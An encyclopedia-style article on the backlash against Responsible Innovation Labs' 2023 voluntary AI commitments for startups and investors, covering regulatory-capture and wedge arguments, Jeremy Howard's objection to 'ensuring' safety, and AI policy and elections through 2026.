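# Criticism of the Responsible Innovation Labs AI commitments from accelerationists and safety advocates

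## What the commitments ask, who wrote them and who signed

The Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors are five promises about how young companies should build artificial intelligence and what the firms that fund them should expect. Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a US nonprofit whose founders come from venture investing and the technology industry, launched them in San Francisco on 14 November 2023, together with a 15-page how-to guide, the Responsible AI Protocol. Although nothing enforces the pledge, it drew an immediate backlash from investors and founders who want AI to develop faster. It is also open to the opposite criticism, that it protects nobody because nobody checks whether signatories keep their promises.

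Most of the signatories are venture capital firms. These firms raise money from outside investors, called limited partners, and buy stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will grow very large. They investigate a company before investing, a step called due diligence, and can advise and press its founders afterwards. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* noted that venture investors don't typically control a company, even though they may hold a majority of it between them. The pledge therefore relies on firms to question companies before investing and encourage them afterwards.

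### RIL and the drafting of the text

RIL grew out of conversations that Jon Zieger began in early 2020, after leaving his job as general counsel of the payments company Stripe. He founded it with Diede van Lamoen, also formerly of Stripe, and Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, a Stripe investor. InfluenceWatch, a website hostile to the group's politics, dates the founding to June 2022, but Zieger was already speaking as RIL's executive director in Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021).

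In that talk Zieger explained why RIL would concentrate on startups. A company can easily change its business model in its first years, but later its promises to investors lock the model in. His example was a conference in 2008 or 2009 where academics warned that online news would sort people into separate "filter bubbles". People from the technology companies replied that most readers got their news elsewhere. Zieger thought somebody should have started measuring the problem then, while it was still easy to fix. RIL would write practical tools first, and hoped eventually to turn them into standards that venture firms would apply when they invest.

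The AI project began in April 2023. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Responsible AI Coalition*, an overview from that summer, names a core working group of twenty that met weekly. Three came from General Catalyst, including Taneja. Others worked at Meta, Salesforce, Grammarly, the AI developer Anthropic and the model-training company MosaicML, and the group also included a dean at MIT and a former chief technology officer of the United States. According to the overview, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were actively contributing to the draft. The involvement of these two leading developers is relevant because critics would later say the pledge served large AI companies. The overview also promised recommendations for industry regulation.

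Axios reported the draft on 27 September, and Taneja presented the plan at a Fortune conference on 3 October. Gaurab Bansal, a former White House staffer, was by then RIL's executive director. The launch was six weeks later, with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo present.

Press accounts blurred the Commerce Department's role. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use*, called the plan a joint effort and wrote that the government would enter into a voluntary agreement with venture firms. A senior department official described a narrower role, telling Axios that the department had "provided feedback" to RIL about its priorities. The same official called voluntary commitments first steps that could serve as "a bridge to regulation", which did not help RIL with people who feared regulation. At the launch, Raimondo presented the pledge as an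 extension of the promises that the White House had obtained from larger AI companies. Seven companies had made those promises in July 2023 and eight more in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The department advised on the text of the RIL commitments and backed it in public, but it was not a member of RIL, a point on which Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) carries a correction.

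### The five commitments

RIL described the commitments as the "what" and the protocol as the "how-to" in its slides for a webinar two weeks after the launch (Silicon Catalyst, *Welcome to our AI Wonderland*, 2023).

The first commitment is to "secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI". A startup does this by setting up internal governance, the rules and responsibilities a company gives itself. The protocol's main tool is a recurring meeting, the Responsible AI Key Stakeholder Forum, where people from every part of the business discuss how to use the technology. Bansal, quoted in Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, reasoned that risk grows when departments work in isolation and the company cannot respond quickly to a crisis.

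The next commitment is to "foster trust through transparency". *A better way to build*, a session description by RIL's chief operating officer, Adams, lists the duties: document how the company builds its AI systems and how people adopt them, give priority to users' privacy, safety and security, and disclose "appropriate information". The company itself judges what is appropriate. The protocol suggests publishing a value statement and a model card. The value statement sets out how the business intends to use AI, what could go wrong and what it is doing about that. The model card is a short document that describes how a model is used and which safety evaluations it has been through, with a new card for each version.

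Under the commitment to "forecast AI risks & benefits", a startup should assess a system before building a product on it. The assessment should cover the system's reliability, security, bias, limitations and potential harms, the data behind the model, and the fit with the company's values. The startup should use the results to shape the product.

The fourth commitment, "audit and test to ensure product safety", is the most technical. RIL wants startups to audit and document what their systems produce, including any bias or discrimination, and to carry out adversarial testing such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Sherry adds monitoring for errors, keeping humans involved when AI informs decisions, and limiting use of a model beyond its stated purposes. The heading is stronger than the one in RIL's summer outline, "Auditing & Evidence of Trustworthiness", because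 a company can produce evidence, but ensuring safety means guaranteeing a result. The guidance under the new heading was more modest, and Bansal himself said "There's no such thing as perfect" and spoke of a baseline.

Last, signatories promise to "make regular and ongoing improvements". For a startup, this means collecting feedback, telling its stakeholders what has changed, and repeating the forecasting and testing as its use of AI develops.

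The commitments for investors are much shorter. Signatory firms agree to encourage their portfolio companies (the companies they already own stakes in) to adopt the protocol, and to take it into account during due diligence. In advice to clients, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expected that signatories would look for risk forecasts, detailed testing procedures, red teaming and evidence of governance structures, and that startups would have to spend more on all of these. But a firm that agrees only to "encourage" adoption and "take into account" the protocol is still free to fund a startup that does none of these things.

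RIL's summaries mention no required reports, outside auditors, deadlines or penalties. In October, Confino had written of signatories "submitting to regular audits", which suggests outside inspectors, but the launch summaries describe companies auditing themselves. Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*, a reprint of the San Francisco Chronicle's launch report, described the commitments as general, with "no clear enforcement mechanism". RIL's summer overview had called the protocol an "accountability mechanism", but all that remained of that idea was investors' freedom to ask companies difficult questions before investing.

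### Who signed

Reports differ on the number of signatories. RIL told the Chronicle that 35 companies and investor groups had signed, and Axios counted 35 investors on launch day. Taneja's launch post gave more than 35 venture firms plus more than 15 other companies, or at least 50 in all. Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol* reported more than 40 venture firms, while PYMNTS wrote both "over 40" and "over three-dozen" in the same article. Most likely, 35 investors had signed when RIL briefed the press, a few more joined around the launch, and the higher total includes signatories that are not venture firms. By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds and others in the technology industry had signed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024).

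The best-known investors on it were General Catalyst, Bain Capital Ventures, Insight Partners, IVP, Lux Capital, Mayfield, Felicis, General Atlantic, Ribbit Capital and SoftBank Investment Advisers. Taneja also named three AI companies, Arthur, Credo AI and Inflection AI, and one charity, the Ford Foundation. Besides signing, Arthur and Credo AI each had a founder in the working group, and InfluenceWatch reports that the Ford Foundation gave RIL $250,000 in 2023.

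It is doubtful that Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member, signed in person. The safest reading is that his company, Inflection AI, signed. One newsletter, Sourcery's *AI's threat to humanity?*, reported that he had signed "along with 50 other investors", but that figure matches Taneja's total for investors and companies together, so the writer was probably looking at the full list. That list included Inflection AI, which Hoffman co-founded, as Meyer (2023) points out in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*. Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), a summary of an interview with Hoffman that same month, covers his views on AI policy but does not mention the pledge.

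### What the founders wanted

In his launch post, Taneja wrote that Silicon Valley had generally denounced President Biden's recent executive order on AI, although the order so far consisted largely of reporting requirements. He worried that it could turn into regulation that slowed innovation and made American companies uncompetitive. His remedy was for the industry to stop treating Washington as an enemy and for investors to hold themselves accountable for what they fund.

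Bansal made a commercial case. "We do believe trust is going to actually lead to scale," he told Axios, adding that it is more efficient to build responsibility in at the start. This is plausible for business software, because a large company buying AI from a startup will ask how the product works and what could go wrong, and a startup with answers ready will close more sales. It is less obviously true of consumer apps, whose users rarely ask such questions. Bansal gave no figures for either. If he is right, startups already have a financial reason to build responsibly and mainly need to be taught how. RIL thought they lacked that instruction. Its adviser Lauren Wagner told Confino that big companies have responsible-AI teams with PhDs and "early-stage companies don't have that".

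RIL also saw itself as a defender of small companies. A person close to the project told Confino that it focused on startups so that AI rules would not end up favouring the biggest players. The worry was regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

The pledge's backers disagreed about how it related to future law. "This is not regulation," Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners said in Venture Daily. In the same article, Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said he expected the group to eventually produce regulation that would make the technology safe and help it advance. He compared investors in AI to Henry Ford, who would want to know whether cars could use public roads before paying for factories. Axios described the effort as partly a way of heading off top-down rules. Despite Bell's statement, a reader who distrusted government could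 find reason for alarm in Farshchi's account and in the Commerce official's use of the word "bridge".

There were many such readers in November 2023. Biden's executive order, signed on 30 October, directed the U.S. Department of Commerce to ask developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety testing and security measures, as the department explained that week. The order left startups largely alone, but many in the industry took it as a first step toward heavier regulation. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had been making the capture argument since the summer. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reported his charge that "bootleggers" were exploiting sincere worries about AI to gain influence over the rules. The word refers to the smugglers who profited from America's ban on alcohol while others campaigned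 for it on moral grounds.

In October Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long essay praising technology and growth that Newcomer said "denigrates the very idea of government oversight". Hoffman, who also calls himself a techno-optimist, thought it "kind of dumb" to suppose that major technologies could have no bad side effects. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement spread mostly online, went further than Andreessen's admirers in business. It holds that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible and that attempts to restrain it do harm. According to Axios, its adherents organised through private meetups and internet memes, and accused their opponents of being Luddites who would deny humanity the benefits of AI. RIL launched its pledge four weeks after the manifesto appeared, with a cabinet secretary in attendance.

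## The political objection: surrender to government and regulatory capture

The first critics of the commitments objected more to the politics of signing them than to the text. Government Technology reported that Marc Andreessen reposted an announcement of the pledge on X and wrote "Absolutely not". Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that he liked Taneja and many of the signatories but objected to the proposal's "philosophy of capitulation". He promised to fight government control over compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The five commitments do not mention compute, but Biden's executive order imposed a reporting duty on models trained with very large amounts of it, so Srinivasan was probably responding to the order as much as the pledge.

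Founders reacted too. PYMNTS quoted the chief executive of a Web3 (blockchain-based internet) company, who thanked RIL for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". It also reported that others in the field had cancelled meetings with venture firms because, they said, such statements "endanger open-source AI research and contribute to regulatory capture". PYMNTS named none of these people and did not say how many meetings were cancelled. The joke about the list spread widely enough that Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a newsletter item on the launch, filed it under "X drama". The newsletter itself complained of vague definitions and a lack of optimism about technology.

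Other critics included Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who asked people to imagine such a pledge at the time databases were invented. The engineer Jeremy Howard objected to the testing clause on technical grounds. Most of the rest made one of two political arguments, and often both. One is that a harmless norm will grow into legal control over who may build AI. The other is that large companies will use the rules to keep out small ones.

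### The wedge argument

Erik Torenberg, an investor and podcast host, explained the first argument most fully in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*, a podcast episode he recorded with his co-host Nathan Labenz soon after the launch. He was speaking for critics he sympathised with. He also said that he liked Taneja and that the commitments, taken alone, were reasonable. His worry was that they were "a Trojan horse or a wedge", and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

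1. A reasonable norm gives standing to whoever speaks for it. If leading investors agree on what responsible building means, the body that defines it gains credibility.
2. That standing can become legal power. An industry that has accepted somebody else's definition of responsibility will struggle to object when a regulator uses it to decide who may build.
3. Some of the people who want that power are hostile. Torenberg had in mind companies looking for protection from rivals, but also people who think capitalism is evil.
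4. Good faith then works against those who showed it. Opponents can shame a moderate for breaking a principle the moderate professed, while people who never professed it have nothing to be ashamed of.

The conclusion is that the industry should not concede "even an inch", including norms that good companies already follow.

Torenberg cited social media as evidence. He said the people who built the platforms were apologetic and naive, and regulators came to dominate them over censorship. Their critics in the press, he said, never examined themselves in the same way. He also cited Andreessen's thought experiment in which anyone starting a website in the 1990s had to register with a governing body first, and much of what people built on the internet never existed.

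The social media example supports the fourth step better than the second. Platforms faced hostile hearings and pressure over what they removed, but nobody in the United States needs a licence to start a social network. Torenberg also gave no example of a platform that refused to apologise and fared better. Labenz pointed out that the website registry never existed.

Better evidence for the second step came from RIL's own side. A Commerce Department official had called voluntary commitments a possible bridge to regulation, and an investor at a signatory firm expected the group to produce some. The critics were right that pledges could lead to law, although this depended on a sympathetic administration staying in office.

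Torenberg then conceded much of the argument. He agreed that self-regulation could head off clumsy law, and suggested that accelerationists publish their own commitments. He thought their objection was to having Taneja as the spokesman, because his outlook was "too European" and too negative about technology. But if a norm written by enthusiasts would be safe, then conceding a norm isn't dangerous in itself, and the dispute is about who writes it. A founder could hold Torenberg's view without thinking that every pledge is a surrender.

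### The capture argument

Regulatory capture works through costs. Writing risk assessments and testing models takes staff time, which burdens a company of ten people far more than one of ten thousand. If the law required this work, large companies would absorb the expense and some small ones would give up. Open-source developers would be worse off still, because they publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to run and change, and so can't control how others use it or withdraw it. Companies that keep their models closed would face fewer competitors, and their investors would profit.

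Some facts about the pledge fit the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI and Anthropic had contributed to the draft, and Inflection AI, which also built large models, signed the final version. But most signatories were venture firms that make their money from young companies, and it would be odd for them to lobby for rules that would harm their own investments. The pledge also created no legal duty, so it could not exclude anyone from the market by itself. The charge against RIL therefore depends on the second step of the wedge argument, in which the norm becomes law.

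The two arguments also differ on who wins. In the wedge argument, enemies of the industry gain control over it, while in the capture argument, the industry's largest companies gain control over the regulator. Torenberg mentioned both kinds of opponent together, but evidence for one argument is often evidence against the other. For instance, if the largest AI companies spend heavily to stop regulation, that weakens the capture argument but doesn't affect the wedge argument.

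Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours regulating powerful models, disputed the claim of regulatory capture in his newsletter thezvi in the week of the launch. His main example was the European Union's AI Act. Negotiators had agreed in October 2023 to put strict duties only on the most capable models, partly to spare smaller European companies. France and Germany then opposed any rules for such models after lobbying by two of those companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mowshowitz thought the large American companies were also mostly lobbying against the rules and were happy to let sincere believers in open source make the public case, an arrangement he called "Baptists and bootleggers in reverse".

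His account of the giants' lobbying relied on other people's reports, but the point about design is sound. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of capability puts its costs on big developers. RIL's commitments have no such threshold, though words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" let a small company do less. A legislator who copied the list without those words would produce something close to what the critics feared.

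### Taneja's reply

Taneja answered on 15 November, the day after the launch. According to PYMNTS, he said it was important to preserve open source, which he credited with a "pivotal role" in making AI competitive and with security benefits. He said it could also help turn political fear into opportunity. He spoke of keeping the best technology out of "the wrong anti-democratic hands" without overreacting and restricting American developers. On regulatory capture, he promised "better feedback cycles so government hears from founders at all stages", rather than only from companies with huge resources and a Washington presence. He also said the country needed to avoid bad or excessive regulation, citing some European proposals, and that internal governance and regulation were different.

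The last point describes the pledge correctly, but it doesn't answer Torenberg, who already accepted that the commitments were voluntary and reasonable. He feared what they would turn into. The promise to small founders addresses capture more directly, since regulators who hear only from big companies tend to write rules that suit them. But it was a promise about future lobbying, and founders had no way to hold Taneja to it. The first two points are also in some tension. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them, including undemocratic governments, and Taneja, as PYMNTS quoted him, gave no rule for deciding which models were too dangerous to publish.

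He later filled in some of this at a Washington Post event that MeriTalk covered, where he described his aim as "governance, self-regulation, and re-establishing trust" more than regulation. He wanted a level playing field for startups, careful adoption of open-source technology, and rules at the "application layer", meaning on products rather than on the models underneath. Such rules would protect people who publish models, but would put the legal burden on companies that build products from them, including a great many startups.

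### Labenz's warning of a backlash

Labenz thought the critics were about to bring on the regulation they feared. He builds AI products at Waymark, a video company, and said he did not want "stupid" reporting requirements either. He had not signed the RIL pledge and dislikes signing statements in general, but he saw the commitments as ordinary good practice and was astonished by the reaction.

In the episode with Torenberg, he said the only federal requirement at issue was to tell the government about models roughly ten times larger than GPT-4 in compute. He guessed that this would affect five to ten companies in the following year. He also said that dozens of surveys showed the public wanted government action on AI, and that neither party's voters felt much sympathy for big technology companies. He argued that the surest way to get heavy regulation was therefore a "self radicalizing technology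 sector" that would not even pay lip service to protecting people. Founders who wanted to avoid such laws, he said, should show that they had the problem under control.

Torenberg brought up self-driving cars, a technology Labenz strongly supports. He said the public sees the people these cars kill but not the people they save, so somebody has to keep talking about the benefits. Labenz answered that a car company would soon be out of business if it responded to a fatal crash by saying that it had no standards and that some people would die. Torenberg's point about persuasion is fair, but companies can advertise benefits while accepting standards. Torenberg then conceded that the accelerationists' approach was less reassuring than it could be, and again recommended self-regulation.

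Labenz's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that voters and legislators notice how the industry treats voluntary pledges, or at least the attitude behind it. Few voters have probably heard of RIL. His argument is stronger when applied to the general defiance that prominent people have shown for years than to this one dispute.

### Whether the boycott hurt

Any damage the boycott did to General Catalyst is hard to see in the firm's size. Eleven months after the launch, Taneja gave Fortune (2024) a breakdown of the firm's latest fundraising of around $8 billion: about $4.5 billion for its venture funds, $1.5 billion for creating companies and $2 billion for separately managed accounts. However, that money came from limited partners, not from the founders who were threatening to boycott the firm.

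Deals are the better test of whether founders avoided firms that signed the pledge. In May 2026 Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced raising over $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation. The announcement, as reproduced by the Chinese-language news aggregator traeai, names two signatories, Lux Capital and General Catalyst, among the three lead investors. General Catalyst also owns stakes in Mistral and Anthropic. In The Transcript Desk's *Hemant Taneja & Packy McCormick on Rethinking Venture*, an interview from July 2026, McCormick described Anthropic as General Catalyst's largest investment. Two of the most sought-after companies in AI thus took the firm's money, though some founders may have quietly gone elsewhere.

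The resentment outlasted 2023, or at least remained useful in marketing. When General Catalyst released an advertisement in May 2026, Justine Moore (2026) of Andreessen Horowitz mocked it on X as an invitation to a "condescending VC who believes they're the moral authority" on which products should exist. Moore added that Andreessen Horowitz was open for business. Axios had observed in 2023 that venture investors who announce their views on AI are always partly advertising to founders.

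### What the two firms now want

General Catalyst continued to discuss AI policy with federal lawmakers after the backlash. Three weeks later, one of its executives spoke at a Senate forum on AI and national security (Carlson, 2023, *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*). In 2024 the firm set up a policy institute. Its position was clearest in May 2025, when a managing director testified before a House subcommittee. Bhargava (2025), in *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava*, asked for a national regulatory framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. He warned that premature rules would drive innovation abroad, but also that "a complete absence of guardrails could lead to real societal harm". He said that model cards, audits and red teaming should be industry best practice, and that General Catalyst routinely assessed ethical and operational risks before investing.

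Andreessen Horowitz entered electoral politics within weeks of the RIL launch, when it announced donations to members of Congress who shared its views. Ben Horowitz called the firm's partners "one-issue voters". In December 2024 Casado said that he no longer wanted to drive the conversation on AI regulation, according to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). His firm remained politically active, and in August 2025 it joined Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the network wants one federal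 law to override state laws, and argues that regulation entrenches established companies and helps China.

The two firms have ended up closer than their quarrel suggests, since both prefer a single federal framework to fifty sets of state rules. They differ on how much that framework should contain. In an interview published on the Andreessen Horowitz website in July 2026, Sinofsky argued that existing laws may already cover many of the risks (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Steven Sinofsky*).

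Leading the Future counts against the capture argument, because the president of the best-known AI company is paying for its campaign against regulation. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that phone calls from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and others persuaded President Trump to cancel an AI safety order hours before the signing. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending models with published parameters, and 235 companies signed it, including Amazon, Nvidia and eventually OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic is on the other side of the election fight, so the big companies are at least divided. A critic could still reply that a weak federal law which cancels stricter state laws is itself a form of capture. That may be right, but founders made a different charge against RIL.

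### Washington after the executive order

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including the reporting duty that had caused much of the alarm. The promises the White House had obtained from large companies were never formally cancelled, but they remained voluntary. At the federal level, the feared shift from voluntary commitments to binding rules was reversed for a time.

It is unclear whether any law or agency took wording from RIL. Lowenstein Sandler expected the text to spread instead through signatories pressing other companies to regulate themselves. Bhargava recommended several of the same practices to Congress without mentioning RIL or its pledge. Similar wording in a law would be weak evidence of RIL's influence, because model cards and red teaming are older than the commitments and a legislator could have found them in many places.

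Federal involvement returned in 2026, starting with the most powerful models. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of worries about hacking, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

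For anyone worried about capture, this is a much better target than RIL's pledge, because large companies took part in the discussions and smaller developers can't read the rules. It also gives people who make the wedge argument something to watch, since a voluntary review could later become compulsory. But it came from a Republican administration dealing with frontier developers, three years after a Democratic one praised a code for startups, and the two have little in common except that both are called voluntary.

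### The November 2026 elections

Leading the Future's candidates did badly in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its camp's biggest bet lost in that state and that most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs were defeated. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is roughly the public mood that Labenz described in 2023.

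It is much weaker evidence that the industry's defiance produced that mood. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) recounts that Democrats won almost everywhere, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. Republicans with AI money behind them would therefore probably have struggled anyway. Data centres also raise local issues, such as electricity bills, that have nothing to do with safety pledges. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Fortune (2026) reported in June, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown faster than any other issue's.

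Spending doesn't clearly distinguish the two sides either. By Gage's figures, groups favouring more safety or tighter control of AI had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, but that count combines the two industries.

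The campaign against regulation also had successes. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI bill, lost a Democratic congressional primary in June after the rival AI networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future also hedged in May, when it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The second half of Labenz's forecast was that hostility to mild standards would end in heavy-handed law. Whether that happens depends partly on a Congress that does not sit until January 2027.

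## The practical objections: safety that cannot be guaranteed and costs for startups

Other objections would apply even if the commitments never led to a law. The best known came from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models. He objected to the fourth commitment, "audit and test to ensure product safety". In a post that PYMNTS quoted, he wrote that it is "literally impossible to *ensure* safety of a general purpose model", meaning a model that people can use for many purposes its maker did not choose. He added that attempts to do so are "likely to *reduce* safety".

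### Howard's reasoning

The post gave no argument, but Howard had published one four months earlier. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. His argument goes like this:

1. A model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. Like a computer or a pen, it is useful for almost anything, so its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it.
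2. The only way to approach such a guarantee is to keep the model itself away from people and offer them a narrow service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.
3. Whoever holds the full model can retrain it and study its parameters, and so has far more power than people who can only use the service. The developer's staff would have this access. So would thieves, and any organisation that could spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought a leading model cost to train.
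4. Most of the people who might defend society against misuse would not have it. The attempt to guarantee safety would therefore concentrate power and make everyone less safe.

Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of models and leave their development alone. Use, for him, meant connecting a model to a system that does something, especially in a high-risk field such as medicine. He accepted disclosure rules for anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and advance safety checks and audits for some of those connections. He also thought regulators could require information about how developers trained their models, much like a nutrition label. He listed "responsible innovation" in a footnote among the things that matter during development. He could have agreed with much of RIL's list and objected mainly to the word "ensure".

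### Products and models

The commitment covers the safety of a product, while Howard's post was about a model. The two are easy to separate for a startup that sells one application, and Howard later separated them himself. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) criticised a California bill for blurring the distinction between releasing a model (handing over its parameters and code) and deploying a system that uses it. Deployed systems, he wrote, "can be carefully tested to identify how they behave in practice". They can also include human oversight and automatic checks on inputs and outputs. This is close to the measures in the fourth commitment, so by Howard's account a startup selling an application can test it usefully.

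The distinction disappears when the model is the product. Howard's example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan and denied the existence of detention camps in Xinjiang. Another developer retrained it using about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version answered both questions differently. The retraining removed propaganda, but the same method can remove a refusal to help with a crime. After either change, the original developer's test results no longer reflect how the model behaves.

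A general-purpose chatbot that a company runs on its own servers falls in between. Howard counts it as a deployed system, and the company can monitor it, block some requests and switch it off. But no set of tests covers everything that millions of people might ask, so "ensure" overstates what testing can do for such a chatbot and, to a lesser extent, for any product. RIL could have fixed this by keeping its draft heading, which called for evidence of trustworthiness.

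RIL's backers were also thinking about models, so changing one word would not have fully answered Howard's objection. General Catalyst says that the people who build AI models "must set guardrails for responsible access and use", and that those who build products should strengthen and adapt those guardrails. The protocol's recommended limits on use are a problem for developers who publish a model, because they can write the limits into the licence but have no technical means of enforcing them.

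### Whether trying reduces safety

Howard's claim that attempts to ensure safety backfire was about laws that would keep powerful models closed, which RIL's pledge did not require. A weaker version of the claim may still apply. A startup with a closed model can give investors better answers about monitoring and limits on use, so founders who need money might keep their models closed. This pressure was probably modest, since General Catalyst itself owns a stake in Mistral, which has published the parameters of many of its models.

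There is also an argument that Howard is wrong about where the danger lies. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating a general-purpose model one application at a time would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He argued that for the most extreme risks, the model itself is the source of the danger, so governments have to regulate it. For other risks, he supported rules on applications.

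If anyone can retrain a model, testing whether it refuses dangerous requests is of little use. It is more useful to test what the model can do, including after its developer has tried to retrain it for harmful purposes. The developer has to do this before release, because nobody can recall a published model. Howard is right that such tests cannot guarantee safety, but they can give a developer a reason to delay or withhold a release.

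Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, made this a practical question in 2026. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* argues that such models will eventually favour defenders, who can repair the flaws they find. Howard would agree. But if everyone got the model at once, attackers could exploit those flaws before defenders repaired them, and the article supports "reasonable and proportionate measures" in the meantime. Few of the startups RIL had in mind will train a model like Mythos, so this risk is a better argument for special rules at the frontier than for the fourth commitment.

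### Investors as judges

PYMNTS also reported complaints that venture investors are poorly equipped to audit AI models and that much of the pledge's language concerned risk to the firms and their limited partners. Analytics India Magazine's *Why are VCs Getting Generative AI Wrong?* called such investors "as new to generative AI as consumers". Its evidence was mostly that investment firms had published inconsistent estimates of AI spending, but estimating spending is a different skill from judging a safety test.

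The complaint about skill partly misreads the pledge, under which companies audit themselves and investors ask about the results. RIL also had technical help with the drafting from a working group that included the chief scientists of Arthur and MosaicML, according to its *Overview*. But those scientists would not be there when a venture firm decides whether to invest, and a partner who cannot tell a serious red-teaming exercise from a superficial one will probably judge by presentation. Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* expected investors to look for "philosophical alignment" and to make companies put more resources into "the concepts and explanations supporting their products". A startup could satisfy both with good writing. A venture firm could hire outside testers, but that is expensive when the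 investment is small.

RIL's sales pitch lends some support to the charge of self-protection. Bansal told Sherry that investors would increasingly ask about risk, and that "public markets are going to care about those risks too". This need not be a fault, because investors and the public often want the same thing. For example, a product that insults its users also loses customers. But their interests diverge over rare, very large harms. A venture firm can usually lose no more than it put into a company, but its possible gain has no limit, so a gamble can be good for the limited partners and bad for everybody else. Due diligence that covers only the investor's risk would tend to miss the risk to others.

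### Vague terms

Even Labenz, who defended the commitments, said companies were left to interpret what "appropriate" transparency meant. This makes things harder for founders, since two signatory firms could read the word differently and ask for different documents. RIL had wanted to avoid this ambiguity. Its working group listed "specific" among the qualities it was aiming for, and Adams described the framework as an answer to the question "How exactly can we make AI responsible?"

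The protocol is fairly specific about which meetings to hold and which documents to write. RIL's summaries are much less specific about results. They give no passing score for tests and name no unacceptable uses. Government Technology noted a similar reluctance among experts and lawmakers, who had avoided saying where AI may not belong, such as in election advertising.

More precise commitments would also have burdened small companies, because a fixed set of tests that suited a medical chatbot would be excessive for a tool that suggests recipes. RIL could have reduced the problem by giving worked examples for several kinds of product.

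### Sinofsky's databases

Sinofsky first compared AI with databases about two weeks before the launch, in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, a Hardcore Software essay against Biden's executive order. He imagined that officials in the 1970s had capped the speed of microprocessors and the number of computers on a network. They would also have strictly limited the size of databases for everyone except IBM, which would have helped write the rules. Sinofsky argued that government in those days "regulated problems we knew about". He contrasted the order's talk of "Trustworthy AI" with Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme, which began when the personal computer was already 20 years old and its failures were well known.

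The comparison is weak as criticism of RIL. Sinofsky's examples are all legal limits on what a machine can do or who can make it, and the commitments contain no such limits. A database company in 1975 could have documented its software, considered who might misuse the records, tested for errors and fixed them without delaying the industry much. Labenz replied differently on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that "a database is an inert tool", whereas AI can plan, reason and use other tools, though he admitted that it did not yet do this especially well. The difference is much clearer now that companies sell AI agents, such as Cognition's Devin, that write and run software.

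Sinofsky has a better point about timing, because people who write safeguards before they have seen many failures may guard against the wrong things. The history of computing partly supports him, since the later American laws Howard lists, on medical privacy, financial data and hacking, dealt with particular uses of computers. But a startup can revise its own testing plan far more easily than Congress can revise a law, and it is expected to keep revising that plan under the fifth commitment.

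### Costs and ordinary product discipline

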